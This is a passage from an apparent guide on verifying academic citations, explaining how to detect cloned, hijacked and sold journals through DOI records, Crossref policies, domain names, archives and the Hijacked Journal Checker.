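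The reference list in a record can also be false. *Detection of metadata manipulations* (2025) describes about 81,000 "sneaked" references in the Crossref records of roughly 2,700 articles from one journal, the International Journal of Innovative Science and Research Technology. These references appear in the registration record but not in the article, so the cited works gain extra citations. In November 2024, Crossref asked the responsible member to explain. An assistant should not treat citations counted from registration records as evidence that a journal is genuine.

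### The Springer Global Publications case

A cloned journal can have real DOIs. In 2024, Springer Global Publications, a company unrelated to Springer Nature, launched near-perfect copies of major publishers' journals. Retraction Watch reported that November that the company had joined Crossref and registered DOIs for papers in 13 imitated journals. Eight of the 13 imitated Elsevier journals, including Fuel and Language Sciences. The others copied titles from Springer, the American Medical Association, the American Public Health Association and an association of eye researchers.

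The company's DOIs all had the prefix 10.70706, but their suffixes resembled those of the genuine publishers. A paper in the false Language Sciences had the DOI 10.70706/j.langsci.2025.93178. Elsevier's DOIs often have the same form, as in 10.1016/j.chroma.2008.01.017, where "chroma" abbreviates the journal's name. For a cloned Springer journal on Latin American religions, the company used a suffix beginning with s41603, and Springer's website identifies the genuine journal by the number 41603.

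The table applies the procedure to the Language Sciences paper as it stood before Crossref acted.

| Step | What an assistant would have found | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Format | Begins with 10. and has a suffix in Elsevier's style | Passes |
| Resolution at doi.org | Opens an article page on sciencedirects.com | Passes |
| Agency | Crossref | Passes |
| Article and journal title | Probably the same in the record and on the page | Passes |
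| Web address | Agrees with the page, but Elsevier's site is sciencedirect.com | Passes unless the assistant knows the genuine address |
| Publisher | Springer Global Publications, although Elsevier publishes the journal | Fails |
| Title search | Another Language Sciences, registered by Elsevier | Fails |

Orduña-Malea advises readers to click on the DOI, confirm that it leads to the right publication, look it up in Crossref and compare the link with the browser's address bar. The false paper would have passed these checks because its DOI was real and led to the page its registrant intended. His separate advice to check the journal's main domain name would have exposed it, but only to a reader who noticed the extra "s". The other addresses, just as easy to miss, included springer.uk.com and that of a cloned eye research journal, which ended in .com instead of the original's .org.

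The publisher's name is the best clue, but a loose text comparison could still miss a false one. A program that looked for the word "Springer" would have accepted Springer Global Publications as the publisher of a Springer journal. The title search avoids this problem by showing two journals with almost the same name under different members. Retraction Watch's table of the 13 journals doesn't give the ISSNs in the false records, so it is unclear whether comparing ISSNs would have helped.

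After the report appeared, the company denied running any journals. It said in Retraction Watch's *Company linked to cloned journals of major publishers denies cloning journals* that it only issued identifiers for customers and did not check or publish their content. But its website had listed the imitated titles as its own publications and advertised help with writing papers and managing peer review.

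The denial also weakened the company's position at Crossref, which lets only a journal's owner or appointed publisher register its DOIs. By 2 December 2024, Crossref had suspended the company for misrepresenting itself on its application form. Ginny Hendricks of Crossref told Retraction Watch that such decisions sometimes take months but this one was "clear cut". Crossref revoked the company's membership on 20 February 2025 and publicly lists the reason as fraudulent use of identifiers and metadata.

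### What a prefix can show

Retraction Watch noted that 10.70706 did not resemble the prefix of either Elsevier or Springer, but Wass regards it as a mistake for an assistant to learn each large publisher's prefix and reject anything else. Established publishers often have several prefixes. Elsevier had 32 when he wrote in October 2024, some of which had once belonged to other organisations. Journals also move between publishers, while their DOIs stay the same.

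Crossref's *Transferring responsibility for titles and DOIs* explains what happens to DOIs when a journal is sold. Suppose an article has the DOI 10.1234/abcd and a publisher with the prefix 10.5678 buys the journal. The article keeps its DOI, but the buyer gains control of the DOI's record, appears in it as the publisher and can change the web address it points to. New articles get DOIs that begin with 10.5678. A legitimate journal can therefore have DOIs with two prefixes, and sometimes one publisher keeps the back issues while another produces the new ones.

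The prefix was a useful clue in the Springer Global Publications case, but it would be unreliable as a general rule. An assistant should use the prefix to find the agency and then read the publisher's name in the current record. If the record names the expected publisher, there is no mismatch, even if the prefix is unfamiliar. If it names an unexpected publisher, the assistant should look for a sale, a merger or a change of publishing partner before suspecting an impostor.

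The record can also be out of date. Crossref changes the owner of a title when the publishers ask, and says it can't monitor who is responsible for every journal. Abalkina recommends checking Crossref against the ISSN Portal, the official register of ISSNs, but the two can differ after a legitimate change of publisher. Crossref's *I'm an editor-in-chief; why can't I request a title transfer* (2024) says that an updated ISSN record is not enough by itself to transfer a title in Crossref, so the portal may list the new publisher while Crossref still lists the old one.

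### Crossref's rules

Crossref creates a title record when a member registers the first article from a journal. The record ties the journal to that member, and nobody else can register DOIs under the same ISSN. A search by ISSN therefore normally returns the genuine journal, even if an impostor has registered the same title without an ISSN. This is why the last step of the procedure uses the title.

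The rule protects only journals that are already in Crossref. Members can register any title that isn't yet in the system, provided they have the legal right to do so. In principle, an impostor could join Crossref, register a print-only journal that had never used DOIs, and become the recognised owner of its title record. A search would then find one journal with the correct ISSN and no duplicate. Crossref checks which journals an applicant plans to register, but the part of that check that looks for an earlier registration by another member would find none in this case.

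A genuine publisher would then have to recover the title. Crossref normally transfers a title only with the consent of the member that holds it. Crossref's *Title ownership dispute resolution*, updated in September 2026, sets out the exceptions. If the holder doesn't answer within 10 working days, the title goes to the member who disputed it. If Crossref has already revoked the holder's membership for misconduct, it can review the evidence and decide for itself. But if the holder contests the claim, the two sides must settle it between themselves or in court. After 90 days without a settlement, the disputing member can ask Crossref to stop anyone from registering new articles. So the publisher named in a record is the organisation that controls the DOIs, but during a dispute it may not be the journal's rightful owner.

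Crossref doesn't judge the quality of what its members publish. It describes a DOI as confirming that an item exists and providing information that others can use to assess it. This policy keeps membership open to small and new publishers, but it also means an assistant should never cite a DOI as evidence of peer review.

Crossref rarely expels members. Its *Suspending or revoking membership* describes a gradual process in which staff first try to solve the problem with the member, then suspend its access, and finally ask a committee of the board to ratify the revocation. According to Crossref (2025), new membership terms in 2025 made the grounds for revocation more explicit and added the misleading use or creation of DOIs. Crossref has about 25,000 members, but as of November 2025 its public list contained only 17 revocations since 2019, nine of them involving the publisher OMICS or organisations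 connected to it. The list omits members removed because of unpaid bills or sanctions, and applicants that Crossref rejected. A registrant's presence on the list is therefore a strong warning, but its absence means very little.

Revoking membership doesn't remove the DOIs. In the Crossref forum thread *Predatory publishers/journals*, a publisher's representative writing as MTP asked whether Crossref deletes the records of predatory publishers. A staff member answered that it never does, because permanence is one of its basic principles. The records also help investigators trace deceptive practices. Crossref was considering a new field to mark records whose registrant had lost its membership. Without that field, an assistant that retrieves a Springer Global Publications record has to look up the company on the separate list to learn what happened.

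### The draft Member Practices

Crossref is writing more specific rules for its members. Amdekar (2026), in *Share your feedback on the new Crossref Member Practices*, announced a consultation on a draft that ran until 9 October 2026. Crossref planned to discuss the responses at its annual meeting on 22 October, send a final version to its board and publish it in December. The final version does not appear to be out as of early December. The latest post on Crossref's blog was then *Good infrastructure is patient work* (20 November 2026), about the annual meeting, and none of the recent posts listed there announced the new rules.

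The draft forbids Crossref members to register DOIs for hijacked or cloned journals, and makes companies that publish journals for others responsible for checking that those journals are neither. It allows two journals to have similar or even identical names if each has its own ISSN and its own official title in the ISSN system. Crossref sees a problem when a journal with the same or a similar title also copies the other's branding or design, or uses a similar web address. An assistant could apply the same test to title search results. A second journal called Language Sciences would not be suspicious for its name alone, but it would be if it were at sciencedirects.com and used Elsevier's page design.

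Crossref also recommends that members include ISSNs in their journal records whenever they have them. According to the draft, a pattern of missing ISSNs could indicate an attempt to hide which journal a member is registering. An assistant can therefore check this field too, but a single missing ISSN is weak evidence because members aren't required to include it. Under the draft, members also may not resell DOI registration, which is the business Springer Global Publications claimed to be in.

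It is unclear how much the new rules will change. Eve (2026), who has studied whether DOIs keep working, called the exercise "a bit pointless" because Crossref still says that it can't intervene in individual cases. He also objected that the draft doesn't cover digital preservation, which he thinks DOIs need in order to be permanent. The first criticism applies better to a single false article in an otherwise legitimate journal than to a cloned journal, because the same passage of the draft allows Crossref to suspend or expel a member when there is compelling evidence of fraud. Crossref had already done that to Springer Global Publications under its older rules, about a week after Retraction Watch published the evidence. Before that report, the company's DOIs worked like any others.

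## Finding the journal's genuine website and current owner

The false Language Sciences paper had a working DOI, and only someone who knew that Elsevier publishes the journal on sciencedirect.com would have seen a problem in its record. An assistant therefore has to find the journal's genuine web address and publisher in sources that the suspect site doesn't control. It then has to check whether the same people still run the journal, because a fraudster may have registered its web address after it lapsed, or a new owner may have bought the title.

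An assistant should not supply a journal's web address from memory. Help Net Security's *You can’t trust AI chatbots not to serve you phishing pages* describes a test in which the security company Netcraft asked chatbots running on OpenAI's GPT-4.1 models for the login pages of 50 brands. Of the domains they suggested, 34% did not belong to the brand. Most of those were unregistered, parked or empty, and a criminal could have claimed many of them. Newer models may do better, but the addresses of obscure journals are probably harder to get right than those of well-known brands.

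### Where to look up the address

| Source | What it records | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Publisher's or learned society's website | Current link to the journal | May drop a journal that has closed or moved |
| ISSN Portal | Title, ISSN, country, and often publisher and web address | Relies on publishers to report changes |
| Norwegian and Finnish registers | Title, ISSN, publisher, link and quality rating | Links can expire |
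| Directory of Open Access Journals (DOAJ) | Address, publisher, fees and review policy | Covers only open-access journals that applied and passed |
| Library catalogues | Publisher, years of publication, earlier and later titles, issues held | Often no web address, and slow to show a sale |
| Warnings from the genuine editors | The false address, sometimes with dates | Appear only after the editors notice |

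The publisher's website is usually the best place to start, provided the assistant finds it without following a link from the suspect page. For example, Diagnosis, the journal that published the chatbot benchmark by Hegedűs and colleagues, has a counterfeit at diagnosisj.com. The real journal has a page on the website of its publisher, De Gruyter. The spreadsheet behind the Hijacked Journal Checker, which Retraction Watch (2022) launched, lists both addresses.

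Sometimes the original journal has no working website. In the December 2025 version of the spreadsheet, about half of the first 98 entries give no working address for the original journal. So if a search finds only one site for a title, that site isn't necessarily genuine.

The ISSN Portal is the official register, but it can be years behind. The Journal of Research on the Lepidoptera closed in 2017, and an impostor then published about 260 articles under its title and ISSN. According to the ISSN International Centre's *The Journal of Research on the Lepidoptera* (2022), the portal's record did not describe the fraud until January 2022. The centre says subscribers will see a note about the misappropriation, so an assistant using the free version may miss it.

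Norway and Finland keep national registers that rate academic journals. University of Turku's *The pitfalls of publishing* recommends the links in the Finnish register, JUFO, as a reliable way to find genuine sites. In Publication Forum's *Hijacked journals as a nuisance to the scientific community* (2024), however, the register's staff said they would review the links for several journals with known counterfeits, because a hijacker might have acquired an address after it expired. They also invited readers to email them with doubts about a journal in the register, which an assistant could suggest to its user. Scopus went further and deleted its links to journal homepages, as Retraction Watch's *Scopus indexed a journal with a fake editorial board* notes.

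DOAJ's staff review a journal when it applies, but they may not hear if it later loses its domain. Abalkina advises journals that lose their domains to tell DOAJ and the citation indexes.

Library catalogues are better for finding out when a journal closed than for finding its website. The Biodiversity Heritage Library, an online library of natural history, holds volumes 1 to 49 of the butterfly journal. Its catalogue entry, *The Journal of Research on the Lepidoptera* (2022), points to a farewell editorial in volume 49 headed "JRL R.I.P.", so an article from volume 50 can't be genuine.

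A warning from a journal's genuine editors can settle which website is real if it is on a page they control. Liverpool University Press posted one such notice, *Journals and publishers facing issues from fraudulent sites* (2024), for readers, authors and other publishers. But hijackers post warnings too. Abalkina reported in *The case of the stolen journal* (2020) that the counterfeit site of Talent Development and Excellence carried a notice telling researchers to beware of "clone websites" with similar addresses. An assistant that trusted this notice would have taken the counterfeit site for the real one.

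### When the sources disagree

A journal may have two genuine addresses. The Hijacked Journal Checker lists two for the Bangladesh Journal of Pharmacology, one on a national journals platform and one on a separate site.

A proposed rule is to prefer the most recently updated source, then look for confirmation from the previous holder of the journal or web address. After a genuine move, the old site often redirects readers or announces the new address. An announcement that appears only on the new site is weak evidence because an impostor could have written it.

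The University of Salamanca's press states that it published Fonseca, Journal of Communication up to issue 26, in 2023. In February 2024 it warned that revistas-fonseca.com and a similar address had no connection with the university. This reads like a warning about a cloned site, but Martín-Martín and Delgado López-Cózar concluded that revistas-fonseca.com seems to be the journal's current home. The site carries a 2024 editorial in which the founding editor hands the journal to a new team, though neither site names the new owner. An assistant can't rely on the editorial alone because it is on the disputed site, but the assistant can still report that Salamanca stopped publishing the journal after issue 26.

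Territorial disputes can also make it unclear who runs a journal. Amsterdam University Press' *Update from SUPRR* describes how misuse of ISSNs during the war in Ukraine led the ISSN International Centre to work with Ukrainian officials on a way to identify each journal's actual source.

### Reading a web address

An assistant can see who controls a web address by reading the domain name from right to left. In ajph.aphapublications.org, the ending is .org and the registered name is aphapublications. Whoever owns aphapublications.org can put any word in front of it, so "ajph" is not evidence that the site belongs to the journal.

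Hijackers put trusted names in subdomains. The counterfeit Central European Management Journal, for example, is at journals.kozminski.cems-j.com. Readers may take "kozminski" to mean Kozminski University in Warsaw, the real journal's home, but the registered domain is cems-j.com.

The address springer.uk.com is harder to read because uk.com belongs to a private company that sells names in front of it, and is not an official British ending. Software that keeps only the last two parts of an address would report the domain as uk.com and lose the part that the hijacker bought. Software can avoid this mistake by using the Public Suffix List, a free list of the endings under which people can register names.

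Other counterfeits change the ending of the web address. The false Acta Scientiae uses ulbra.org, while the Brazilian university that publishes the real one uses ulbra.br. Retraction Watch found a copy of JAMA Ophthalmology at jamanetwork.international instead of jamanetwork.com. Small changes in spelling are also common. A counterfeit of Atomic Spectroscopy has an extra "o" in "spectroscoopy". A counterfeit of the botanical journal Blumea uses leidenunivnl.org, which imitates Leiden University's leidenuniv.nl. A commenter on Retraction Watch's report predicted that hijackers would soon use homoglyphs, characters from other alphabets that look the same as Latin letters. Software can detect these by converting the address to its plain-text form, which begins with "xn--".

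A counterfeit journal can have a more convincing address than the genuine one. The counterfeit China Biotechnology is at china-biotechnology.com, while the genuine journal is on a page of manu60.magtech.com.cn. An assistant that judged by appearance would choose the wrong site, so it should compare the suspect domain, character by character, with an address from an independent source.

### Registration data

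WHOIS and its newer replacement, RDAP, are public lookup services that show a domain's creation date, the company that handled its registration and sometimes its owner. Abalkina told Retraction Watch that people who suspect a hijacking should look there for a recent date and an anonymous registration.

In the Springer Global Publications case, the company's own domain and sciencedirects.com both dated from 18 September 2024, and springer.uk.com dated from 11 November. Yet two of the DOIs for papers on sciencedirects.com contained the year 2023, before that domain existed.

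A recent registration date or a hidden owner doesn't prove fraud. Genuine journals sometimes move to new domains and bring their older papers along, and many registration companies hide owners' names by default. Even a stranger who buys a journal's old domain usually isn't a hijacker. Plagiarism Today's *How to Steal an Entire Academic Journal* summarises John Bohannon's 2015 search of about 12,000 indexed journals, which found 24 whose domains had recently gone to new buyers. Most of the buyers were ordinary domain dealers. Two of the domains led to working imitation journals, and at least one more led to a half-finished site that was accepting manuscripts.

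An old creation date doesn't prove that a site is genuine, because the date usually stays the same when a buyer gets the domain before the registry deletes it. If the registry deletes the domain and someone registers it again, the record shows a new date.

### When the address is right

After a domain takeover, every source in the table may still list the suspect site's address, because it was correct when they recorded it, so their agreement shows only who used to own the domain. The assistant has to find out how the site has changed. The best source for that is the Wayback Machine, the Internet Archive's collection of dated copies of web pages.

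Abalkina compares an archived copy of the genuine Russian Law Journal site from 31 March 2019 with the hijacked site of 2025. Both use the domain russianlawjournal.org, but the homepage address changed from one ending in /jour to one ending in /index.php/journal, which suggests that somebody rebuilt the site. The hijacked journal had accepted hundreds of papers from different disciplines. According to an earlier article by Abalkina, the genuine journal stopped publishing in 2021, its domain expired at the end of 2022, and the imitation was online by January 2023.

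Most journals have no investigator to reconstruct their history. The following method is a proposal for finding the date of a change:

1. Open an archived copy from a time when the journal was certainly genuine.
2. Compare its publisher, editors, subject, fees and contact details with those on the current site.
3. If they differ, open a copy from about halfway between the two dates, and keep halving the interval until two neighbouring copies bracket the change.
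4. Check whether the domain's creation date falls in that interval, and whether any copy shows a blank page, adverts or an offer to sell the domain.
5. Find the last genuine issue in an archived contents list or a library catalogue.

A site can also change because of a redesign or a new publisher, so a difference in step 2 is only a reason to keep checking. A period when the domain was for sale is much stronger evidence of a hijacking. The archive may hold few copies of an obscure journal's site, so the assistant may be able to give only a range of years for the change.

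Articles that the real journal published before losing its web address remain genuine, because its editors accepted them under its own procedures. An assistant can cite a 2019 article from the Russian Law Journal, but it should link to an archived copy, because the impostor now controls what appears at the original address.

The cut-off should be the last genuine issue, not the day the site changed, because an impostor can backdate papers to fill the gap between a journal's closure and the takeover. Abalkina regards all 59 papers that Web of Science indexed for the Russian Law Journal in 2022 and 2023 as potentially the hijackers' work, even though the domain didn't expire until the end of 2022.

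Because the butterfly journal had never used DOIs, its hijacker could pose as the Lepidoptera Research Foundation, using the foundation's former domain, and register real ones with Crossref. The Biodiversity Heritage Library counts 262 false articles, only three of them about butterflies or moths. The fraud came to light in January 2022, when a tweet about the death of Rudolf Mattoni, who had written the journal's farewell editorial, led the researcher Roderic Page to the revived site. An assistant checking one of these articles in 2020 would have found the correct web address and ISSN and a working DOI. The main clues were the journal's closure in 2017 and the articles' unrelated subjects.

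After Crossref transferred the title to BHL, the library redirected the false DOIs to a page that explains the fraud. An assistant will miss this explanation if it only confirms that a DOI resolves and doesn't open the page.

### Journals that changed hands legally

A sale can be harder to detect than a takeover, because the new owner may have a legal right to the title, the ISSN and the web address. In their study of 36 bought-out journals, Martín-Martín and Delgado López-Cózar started with one buyer, Oxbridge Publishing House. They found no link between the company and either Oxford or Cambridge. The company claimed on its website that it had operated since 2004, but its entry in the British company register dates from September 2022. They used British and Malaysian company records and invoices to authors to find related firms that shared directors, postal addresses and an email address.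 They then looked for journals that these firms claimed to publish.

The usual sources rarely confirmed the sales. Only six of the 36 journals named their publisher on their websites. The ISSN Portal listed no publisher for 13 of the 36 and showed a change of owner for only two. Of the 28 journals with Crossref DOIs, 12 had records showing a new publisher, but seven of those journals' owners remained unclear because the company named might have been an intermediary. Most of the evidence came from former editors, invoices and the buyers' own websites, where buyers claimed 28 of the journals. A claim on a buyer's website is weak evidence by itself, since a hijacker could make the same claim. It becomes convincing when a former editor or publisher confirms the sale.

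At least 16 of the journals had charged authors nothing before the change and then introduced a fee, most often £2,000. At least 11 others raised their fees. Revista de Psicología del Deporte raised its fee from €300 to £5,000, with a discount for authors in Spain and Brazil. The journals' output also rose. After its sale, Tobacco Regulatory Science handled as many articles in two months as it previously had in two or three years, and many had nothing to do with tobacco. Kurdish Studies also published an off-topic paper, about nurses at a hospital in Peshawar, Pakistan.

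The study uses selected examples for subject matter, but its figures on authors' countries also suggest a break with the journals' former communities. In the Turkish journal Eurasian Journal of Educational Research, the share of papers by authors in Turkey fell from 81% to zero.

The researchers also tested 18,854 DOIs that Web of Science and Scopus listed for the journals. More than a third (6,519) were not registered with any agency, and over 90% of these belonged to documents from 2020 to 2024. But for some journals, the researchers dated the handover partly by when unregistered DOIs first appeared, so those cases are not independent evidence that the problem began with the sale.

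In January 2025, the registered DOIs for almost all of Comunicar's articles had stopped working properly and led only to the journal's homepage. The articles themselves were inaccessible. An article about electronic contracts in the International Journal of Cyber Criminology carried a borrowed Zenodo DOI that led to a figure from a paper on crickets.

By January 2025, Web of Science had stopped covering 11 of the 17 journals it had indexed, and Scopus had discontinued eight of the 36. Scopus had also deleted 962 records from six of the journals without leaving a public trace, including all 797 of its Kurdish Studies records from 2023 and 2024. That April, Nature reported in a news story about Martín-Martín and Delgado López-Cózar's study that Scopus had delisted all 36. But in a forum post written in July 2025 or later, Martín-Martín said that Scopus had announced the delisting but not yet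 carried it out. An assistant should check each journal's current entry rather than rely on either account.

### Profesional de la Información

A Crossref record can list the old publisher long after a journal is sold. In October 2023, the editor-in-chief of Profesional de la Información, a Spanish journal of communication and information science, told members of its editorial board that a division of the publisher OAText had bought the journal and would take over on 1 January 2024. Calls for papers that January named Oxbridge Publishing House instead. The journal's contact page listed Oxbridge in June 2024 but no longer did by November.

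Crossref's records showed none of these changes. New articles still had DOIs with the former publisher's prefix, 10.3145, and their records still listed that publisher, Ediciones Profesionales de la Información. The latest that Martín-Martín found were from July 2025, a year and a half after the handover. An assistant comparing the website with the registration record would have found the expected publisher and an unbroken series of DOIs.

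Martín-Martín accepts that a journal's owner may pay another company to register its DOIs, but he suspects the confusion is deliberate. Crossref replied that it would ask the former publisher whether it was still responsible for the journal.

Other evidence was easier to find. Two articles had completely different titles in Crossref and on the journal's website. Articles from before 2007, many years before the sale, had disappeared from the site, so their DOIs no longer worked. Web of Science delisted the journal in 2025 and gave citation manipulation as one of its reasons. An assistant that suspects an unannounced sale should search for statements by editors and compare archived copies of the journal's contact and fee pages, even when the DOI record looks normal.

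### Giving a date and a warning

An assistant should not call these 36 journals hijacked. The buyers appear to have acquired them legally, and the label would also cast doubt on papers that the original editors had reviewed. Users need to know when the journal was sold, whether the article was published before or after the sale, and what is known about peer review since then.

For an article in volume 11 of Kurdish Studies, the assistant might add this note: "This journal changed owners in 2022. Its former editors say that articles after volume 10, issue 2 have not been peer reviewed." An article from volume 8 would not need this warning. The assistant should also copy the journal's title exactly, because the former editors later founded Kurdish Studies Journal with the publisher Brill, and a careless assistant could mistake their new journal for the impostor.

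Most sales come with no such clear statement about peer review. Issue 78 of Comunicar was the first under Oxbridge, but one of the issue's authors said it included articles reviewed by the former editorial team. Scopus removed all 20 of the issue's records anyway. For articles like these, the assistant should report the change of ownership without claiming that nobody reviewed them. If it can't establish the date of the sale, it should give the narrowest range the evidence supports.

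If someone else has taken over a journal's domain, the assistant can accurately call the journal "hijacked", but the warning should include a date. For a 2023 paper from russianlawjournal.org, the assistant could write that the genuine Russian Law Journal stopped publishing in 2021 and that the paper probably comes from an impostor using its old address. Without the date, a user might also discard the journal's genuine articles from 2019.

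## Using hijacked-journal lists and citation indexes

An assistant should look early in the Hijacked Journal Checker. Tracing a journal's owner and dating a takeover can take many lookups, and Anna Abalkina has already done much of that work for the several hundred counterfeit sites listed there. Using a citation index to clear a journal of suspicion is much less safe, because hijackers have got thousands of papers into Scopus. Many researchers nevertheless assume that a journal must be genuine if Scopus lists it.

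### What the Hijacked Journal Checker contains

The Checker is a free spreadsheet with one row for each counterfeit site. Each row gives the title, web address and ISSN that the hijacker uses, and the corresponding details for the original journal. In the version that Retraction Watch updated on 6 April 2026, the Chinese Journal of Evidence-Based Medicine has two rows, for counterfeits at cjebm.net and cjebm.org. Both rows give cjebm.com as the genuine site, and the ISSN is 1672-2531 for all three.

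A program that expects exactly one address in every cell could misread some rows. The row for the journal Cithara has no address for the counterfeit, and Biogecko's has the words "expired domain" in place of the original's address. For Bionatura, the cell for the original contains two addresses with comments: revistabionatura.com, which has ceased publication, and bionaturajournal.com, a new journal. The counterfeit is at revistabionatura.org.

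The spreadsheet has no column for dates, so after a domain takeover the assistant still has to find the journal's last genuine issue.

According to Retraction Watch's methods page for the Checker, Abalkina looks for sites that share papers or a page template with known hijacked journals. She also looks for journals whose output in citation databases rises sharply within months, and for citations unrelated to a journal's field. She gets other leads from readers and from comments that researchers post on public sites such as Scimago, which ranks journals. To confirm a case, she examines the suspect's title, ISSN, indexing, domain registration, editorial board and archive.

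An entry records an expert's judgement, and the methods page sets no minimum number of signs for a listing. When Abalkina can't identify the journal that was hijacked, the cell for the original journal carries a comment that the authentic journal is unknown but the site is "very likely" a hijacker. An assistant should pass that uncertainty on to the user.

The list began in May 2022 with just over 100 entries. It had 200 a year later (Retraction Watch, *Weekend reads*, 2023) and more than 300 by December 2024 (Retraction Watch, *Weekend reads*, 2024). When it passed 400 in December 2025, Abalkina told Retraction Watch that it was gaining 70 to 80 hijacked journals a year. It has grown since. Between the start of the alphabet and The Dickensian, the April 2026 version has three entries that were not in Retraction Watch's version of 6 December 2025: Applied Finance Letters, Arzneimitteltherapie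 and Computer Engineering Journal. These totals don't measure how fast the fraud is growing, because a new entry may describe a site that had been running for years.

Abalkina keeps sites on the list after they go offline. Some hijackers abandon a counterfeit site when someone exposes the fraud, and let the address expire. Their papers remain in other people's reference lists, so an assistant can use the Checker to trace references whose links no longer work. But a listed address may no longer belong to a hijacker, since Abalkina knows of rare cases in which a court decision or other legal action cleared the domain or its content. If the current site looks unrelated to the journal, the assistant should open an archived copy from around the article's date.

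### Other lists

The Checker covers hijacked journals found or active since 2020, because most earlier sites were no longer available to examine. Abalkina (2025) describes three alternatives, none of which can replace it.

| List | Status | Best use |
|---|---|---|
| Hijacked Journal Checker | Free and still growing | Sites active since 2020 |
| Beall's list of hijacked journals | No updates since 2017 | Older cases |
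| Cabells Predatory Reports | Subscription only | A second opinion, if the user's library subscribes |
| UGC-CARE Cloned Lists I and II | Future unclear since 2025 | Journals that Indian authors use |

Cabells, a company that sells journal data, treats hijacking as one of many criteria in its database of deceptive and predatory journals. A journal may be listed there for another reason, so an assistant should check why it was listed before calling it hijacked.

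India's University Grants Commission introduced the UGC-CARE list of acceptable journals in 2018 for judging researchers' work. It also kept two lists of clones, one for Indian journals and one for journals in international databases. In February 2025 the Indian press reported that the commission was discontinuing the main list, and Abalkina could not tell whether anyone would continue to update the clone lists. An assistant that finds a copy of either clone list should treat it as a record of past cases, because a journal missing from it may have been cloned recently.

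### Looking up a site

Abalkina advises checking whether both the journal and the exact web address appear in the Checker. The procedure below is a proposed way to do this with software.

1. Open the current spreadsheet and confirm that all of it has loaded.
2. Reduce the suspect address to its domain, including any subdomain but leaving out "https://", "www." and everything after the first single slash.
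3. Search for that domain in the column of hijackers' addresses.
4. If there is no match, search for the title and the ISSN, and compare the suspect domain with the original's address in every row that turns up.
5. If the domain matches neither the counterfeits nor the original, treat the site as unresolved and continue with other checks.

The first step matters because a browsing tool may return only the beginning of a long spreadsheet. The first 98 rows only go up to the letter D, so an assistant that received only those would wrongly conclude that the Seybold Report has no entry.

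An assistant should compare domains rather than full addresses because some rows in the hijacked-journal list give the address of a single page. The row for the counterfeit American Journal of Ophthalmology gives the address of one article on sciencedirects.com, so a comparison of full addresses would miss every other page on that site. Comparing domains also shows when one host carries several counterfeits. For example, the list has false versions of Afinidad and Chemija on opensubmissionsystem.com, so a third journal on that domain would be suspect even if it weren't on the list.

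An assistant should use ordinary software to compare web addresses and accept only exact matches. One counterfeit of Corrosion Management is at icorr.org.uk, while the genuine journal is at icorr.org. A search that allows small spelling differences would confuse the two, and so would a language model comparing them by general impression.

A title or ISSN match on a hijacked-journal list shows only that someone has impersonated the journal. Retraction Watch's *How many times can a journal be hijacked?* reports at least five counterfeit sites for The Seybold Report, a trade publication about graphic arts technology. An Indian network created the first site in 2020 and deceived authors with it until 2021. Papers from that site entered Scopus, which has since deleted them.

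If a user asks about an article from the Seybold Report, and the assistant finds several rows for that title in the Checker, it has to compare the article's web address with all of them. If it checks only the first row, it may clear an article from one of the other counterfeits. It shouldn't reject the article just because the title is listed, since that would also rule out everything the genuine publication ever printed. Even if the article is genuine, the assistant shouldn't assume it was peer reviewed, because trade publications usually don't have peer review.

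Many references give a journal's title, volume and year but no link. For these, we propose that the assistant search for the article's exact title, find the page that hosts it, and look up that page's domain. If it can't find the page, it can still tell the user that the journal has known counterfeits and that the reference doesn't show which version published the article.

### Why a missing entry proves little

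A counterfeit journal can operate for months before anyone notices it. An unknown person registered the domain of the false Annals of the Romanian Society for Cell Biology in October 2020. The site came to light around May 2021, after the Russian scholar Dmitry Dubrovsky noticed an article on the Soviet war against Germany in what was supposed to be a journal of biochemistry and genetics. By then, Abalkina reports in *How hijacked journals keep fooling one of the world’s leading databases*, the counterfeit had published more than 5,000 papers in 2021.

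Discovering a hijacked journal often depends on luck. Müller learned about the counterfeit of his journal when an author who had submitted her paper to both sites wrote to ask why one had accepted it and the other had rejected it. Authors who have paid a hijacker may keep quiet, and those Müller spoke to feared for their reputations. A closed journal may have no editor left to receive complaints.

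In late 2023, the Checker was missing many known hijacked journals. It had 236 entries, while Abalkina had collected 321 hijacked journals from three lists for her study of Scopus, according to a Science news story that Heins (2023) reposted as *Leading scholarly database listed hundreds of papers from ‘hijacked’ journals*. At least 85 of the 321 journals therefore had no entry, though some of them probably predate 2020. Counterfeits that nobody has reported are missing from every list. Hegedűs and colleagues added 10 newly detected hijacked journals in medicine alone when they assembled their chatbot benchmark.

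The larger the share of counterfeits the Checker lists, the more a missing entry should reassure an assistant, but nobody knows that share. Suppose an assistant puts the chance that a site is counterfeit at 10%, and the Checker lists half of all counterfeits. Finding no entry would lower the chance to about 5%. But the Checker probably lists very few month-old counterfeits, so for a site that new, the chance would stay close to 10%.

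The Checker has a form for reporting suspected cases. If an assistant finds good evidence against an unlisted site, it can suggest that the user report the site and include the genuine journal's address, if known.

### Hijacked papers in Scopus

An assistant that searches Scopus may mistake the genuine journal's profile for the suspect site's. It may also find the suspect article itself, because Scopus has sometimes added papers from a counterfeit journal to the genuine journal's profile.

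Abalkina (2024), in *Challenges posed by hijacked journals in Scopus*, calls the infiltration of such databases "indexjacking". She searched Scopus for the 321 hijacked journals and found at least 67 whose hijackers had infiltrated it since 2013. For 33 journals, Scopus only contained papers from the counterfeit; for 23, it only linked to the counterfeit's website from the journal's profile; and for 11, it did both. In total, Scopus had unauthorised papers from 44 hijacked journals and false links for 34.

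The 67 journals are about one in 400 of the more than 26,000 active journals in Scopus, but about a fifth of the hijacked journals that Abalkina looked up. A journal picked at random from Scopus is therefore unlikely to be hijacked. When an assistant already suspects a site, the one-in-five figure is more relevant, because it shows that many counterfeits pass this check. That figure may be too high for counterfeits in general, since investigators find some of them, including Abalkina's own first case, by noticing their papers in Scopus.

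Abalkina couldn't establish the hijackers' method for half of the 67 journals. In some of the other cases, the hijackers had acquired an expiring domain that Scopus already linked to. In others, they had got Scopus to replace the genuine link with their own.

In the five years before 2021, Scopus indexed fewer than 100 articles a year from the Annals of the Romanian Society for Cell Biology. By mid-May 2021, it had added nearly 3,200 from a counterfeit of the journal for that year alone, and the journal's Scopus profile linked to the counterfeit site. Papers from hijacked journals then made up 41.5% of everything Scopus had indexed that year from authors in Uzbekistan, 8.4% from authors in Iraq and 1.5% from authors in India.

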